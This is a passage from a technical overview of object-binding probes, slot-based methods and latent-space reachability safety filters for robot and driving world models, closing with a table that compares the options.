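An accuracy of 90.2% does not mean that 90% of objects are intact. Same-object pairs make up 27.4% of the total, so if all the errors were on those pairs, the probe would get more than a third of them wrong. The probe's answers can also be inconsistent, as when it links a pedestrian's head to the torso and the torso to the legs, but not the head to the legs. Someone then has to choose a rule for turning pairs into objects.

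Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, shows where the errors occur. For two patches of the same object at distance d, the probability that a probe links them is roughly

P(same object | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c.

On COCO, with the newer DINOv3, the length scale λ was about 5.5 patches and the floor c was about 0.43. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. In a test on another dataset, accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for objects of two to four patches and 61.6% for objects of at least 64 patches. A bus close to the camera is therefore much more likely to be split into several units than a distant pedestrian.

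The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to separate two objects of the same class than two of different classes. The difference was 27.8 points for small objects on COCO, such as distant pedestrians. Two people standing side by side are thus among the hardest cases for the probe, as they are for slots. Partial occlusion made no difference once Singal controlled for object size.

Dey and colleagues compared this kind of probe with slots on patch pairs from COCO. For small objects, the probe was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for DINOSAUR and 69.8% for FT-DINOSAUR. For large objects, FT-DINOSAUR was right 75.4% of the time and the probe 71.1%. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from outlined objects and the slots did not.

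### Latent safety filters

A system can also check safety without finding any objects. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a classifier ℓ(z) on latent states from images that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It returns a negative number when the whole scene looks unsafe. A second function, V, measures whether the robot can still avoid such a scene:

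V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

z′ is the world model's prediction of the next state. Suppose a car at 30 mph is ten metres from a pedestrian and can't swerve. It has not yet broken the two-metre rule, so ℓ is positive. But it needs about 13 metres to stop, so a correct V is already negative. The filter should therefore act earlier, when braking can still help. It lets a planned action through if V stays above a threshold and otherwise takes the safest action it knows.

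These filters are best used for rules that are hard to write in terms of objects. In one test, a robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. With a badly trained controller, the filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, though about a quarter of runs still had one. In a simulated task, it reduced the share of runs in which the robot knocked over a block from 36% to 20%.

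Splits, mergers and identity switches don't directly affect a filter of this kind, because it never assigns objects to slots. It typically fails when a safe and an unsafe scene have the same latent state. For example, if the encoder drops a distant pedestrian, the filter can't distinguish the occupied road from an empty one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes how, in this situation, a filter that rarely accepts unsafe actions must also reject the safe ones. In the paper's comparison, using a separate encoder trained only on safety labels led to the fewest rejections of safe actions.

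*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of missing information. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the system is breaking a rule now, for example because a van hides a pedestrian. In a prediction gap, a violation is visible when it happens, but the model can't reliably predict it. The paper proposes tests for both gaps that don't require more driving.

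Errors in the world model also affect V. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. When recent predictions have been poor, the filter becomes more conservative by using the lowest safety value within a range of plausible errors. Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfectly calculated V gives assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

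A filter is also harder to change than a formula over slots. Reducing the limit from two metres to 1.5 changes one number in the formula, but the classifier would need new labels and V would need retraining. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid at runtime by giving an example image. One image still can't express "every person", and a refusal doesn't identify the pedestrian who caused it. Engineers could run a filter alongside a slot-based check, preferably with separate encoders so that both are less likely to miss the same pedestrian.

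### The options side by side

| Option | What a specification can refer to | Labels needed for training | How errors show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots | Each slot's class, position and predicted motion, through readouts | None for the slots; some for the readouts | Masks show splits and mergers; leakage shows only in probes and interventions |
| Segmentation model | Each outlined object in a recorded frame; predicted states need separate dynamics | Many outlined objects, though pretrained models exist | Missing or misplaced outlines, and lost or swapped people in crowded video |
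| Guided slots (CTRL-O) | An object that someone names or describes | Descriptions, plus centre points where a category repeats | The named slot's mask covers the wrong object |
| Physical latents (PIWM) | Named quantities such as position and speed, for a fixed set of objects | Rough measurements and known equations of motion | Predictions disagree with sensors; objects outside the equations are absent |
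| Patches with a same-object probe | Groups of patches, once someone chooses a grouping rule | Outlined objects for the probe | Contradictory pairs, broken large objects and merged neighbours of one class |
| Latent safety filter | The whole scene, as safe or unsafe | Safe and unsafe examples for each rule | Accepted failures and refused safe actions, with no object to blame |
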